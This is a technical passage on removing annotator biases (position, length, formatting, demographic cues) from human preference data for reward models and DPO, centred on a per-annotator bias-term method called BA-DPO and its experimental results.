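The easiest default to remove is a preference for one position. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's and annotators add 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. A then wins 80% of the time when shown first (log-odds of 1.4) and 65% when shown second (log-odds of 0.6). The average of the two log-odds is the true gap of 1, and half their difference is the default of 0.4. Averaging the log-odds is better than pooling the votes from both orders, which gives a slightly smaller gap of 0.96.

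Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't correct for annotators' preferences about length, formatting or familiarity, because these features move with the response. Bharadwaj and colleagues address them by adding training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is always the rejected one. Their reward model's disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its overall score on RewardBench stayed about the same. The method requires the developer to decide in advance that the feature is unwanted.

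Pairs of known quality can be used to estimate η and k separately. If annotators' log-odds are 0.5 on pairs with no true gap and 1.3 on pairs with a gap of 1, then η is 0.5 and k is 0.8. Both sets of pairs need to contain the same cue, such as a difference in length between the two responses, and the estimates apply only to comparisons of similar difficulty.

### Giving each annotator a bias term

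Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build the default term into DPO. The developer names an attribute, such as length or Markdown formatting, and sets g(y) to 1 for responses that have it and 0 for those that don't. Annotator j gets a bias parameter θⱼ, and

Pⱼ(A over B) = σ( β·log( π(A)/π_ref(A) ) − β·log( π(B)/π_ref(B) ) + θⱼ·(g(A) − g(B)) ).

The bias term stays outside the policy, so Z cancels as before. When both responses have the attribute or both lack it, the loss is ordinary DPO. When only one has it, the bias accounts for part of the choice. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every label a weight of 0.5. If θⱼ = 1, a label that favours the response with the attribute has a weight of 0.27 instead, and a label that favours the other response has a weight of 0.73.

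Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average, provided shared comparisons link all the annotators. If we add c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtract c from every θⱼ, the changes cancel in each comparison. For example, annotators who share a bias towards long answers would make the same choices as unbiased annotators would if long answers were better.

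The choice of c has a large effect on the policy. The odds of a response with the attribute, relative to an otherwise identical one without it, are multiplied by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1, a c of only 0.2 multiplies those odds by about 7.4. The labels don't determine c, so Ferrara and colleagues normally set it using the reference policy, and the trained policy then keeps the reference's rate of the attribute. The alternative is to set a target rate, such as one half, which they call a normative decision.

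The loss is the same for every c, so it doesn't enforce the reference's rate. In the experiments, the rate stays near the reference's because training starts from π_ref with every θⱼ at zero, and the bias parameters then absorb most of the shared bias before the policy does. How much they absorb depends on how the developer sets them up. With m separate parameters, the average bias moves m times more slowly than with a single shared mean plus individual deviations, which gives the policy more time to absorb the bias.

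To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that suggest a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards each favoured attribute. DPO raised the probability of a favoured attribute from about one half to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. This is a favourable test, because the simulated annotators followed exactly the model that BA-DPO assumes. When the developer declared only one of the two attributes, BA-DPO removed only part of the policy's bias towards that attribute and left the bias towards the other.

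On MultiPref, with 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's increase in length without lowering judged quality. Nobody knows the right amount to remove here, because some of the longer answers may have been better.

BA-DPO also treats each annotator's bias as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may gradually change what annotators reward. If people working under the same conditions shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the effect. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of such a shift.

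The attribute can also be a continuous quantity, such as a response's log-probability under the base model. Each θⱼ would then be one annotator's α, and the labels would show which annotators favour familiar text more than others do. The labels wouldn't determine the average α, so a developer would need independent ratings of quality to estimate it.
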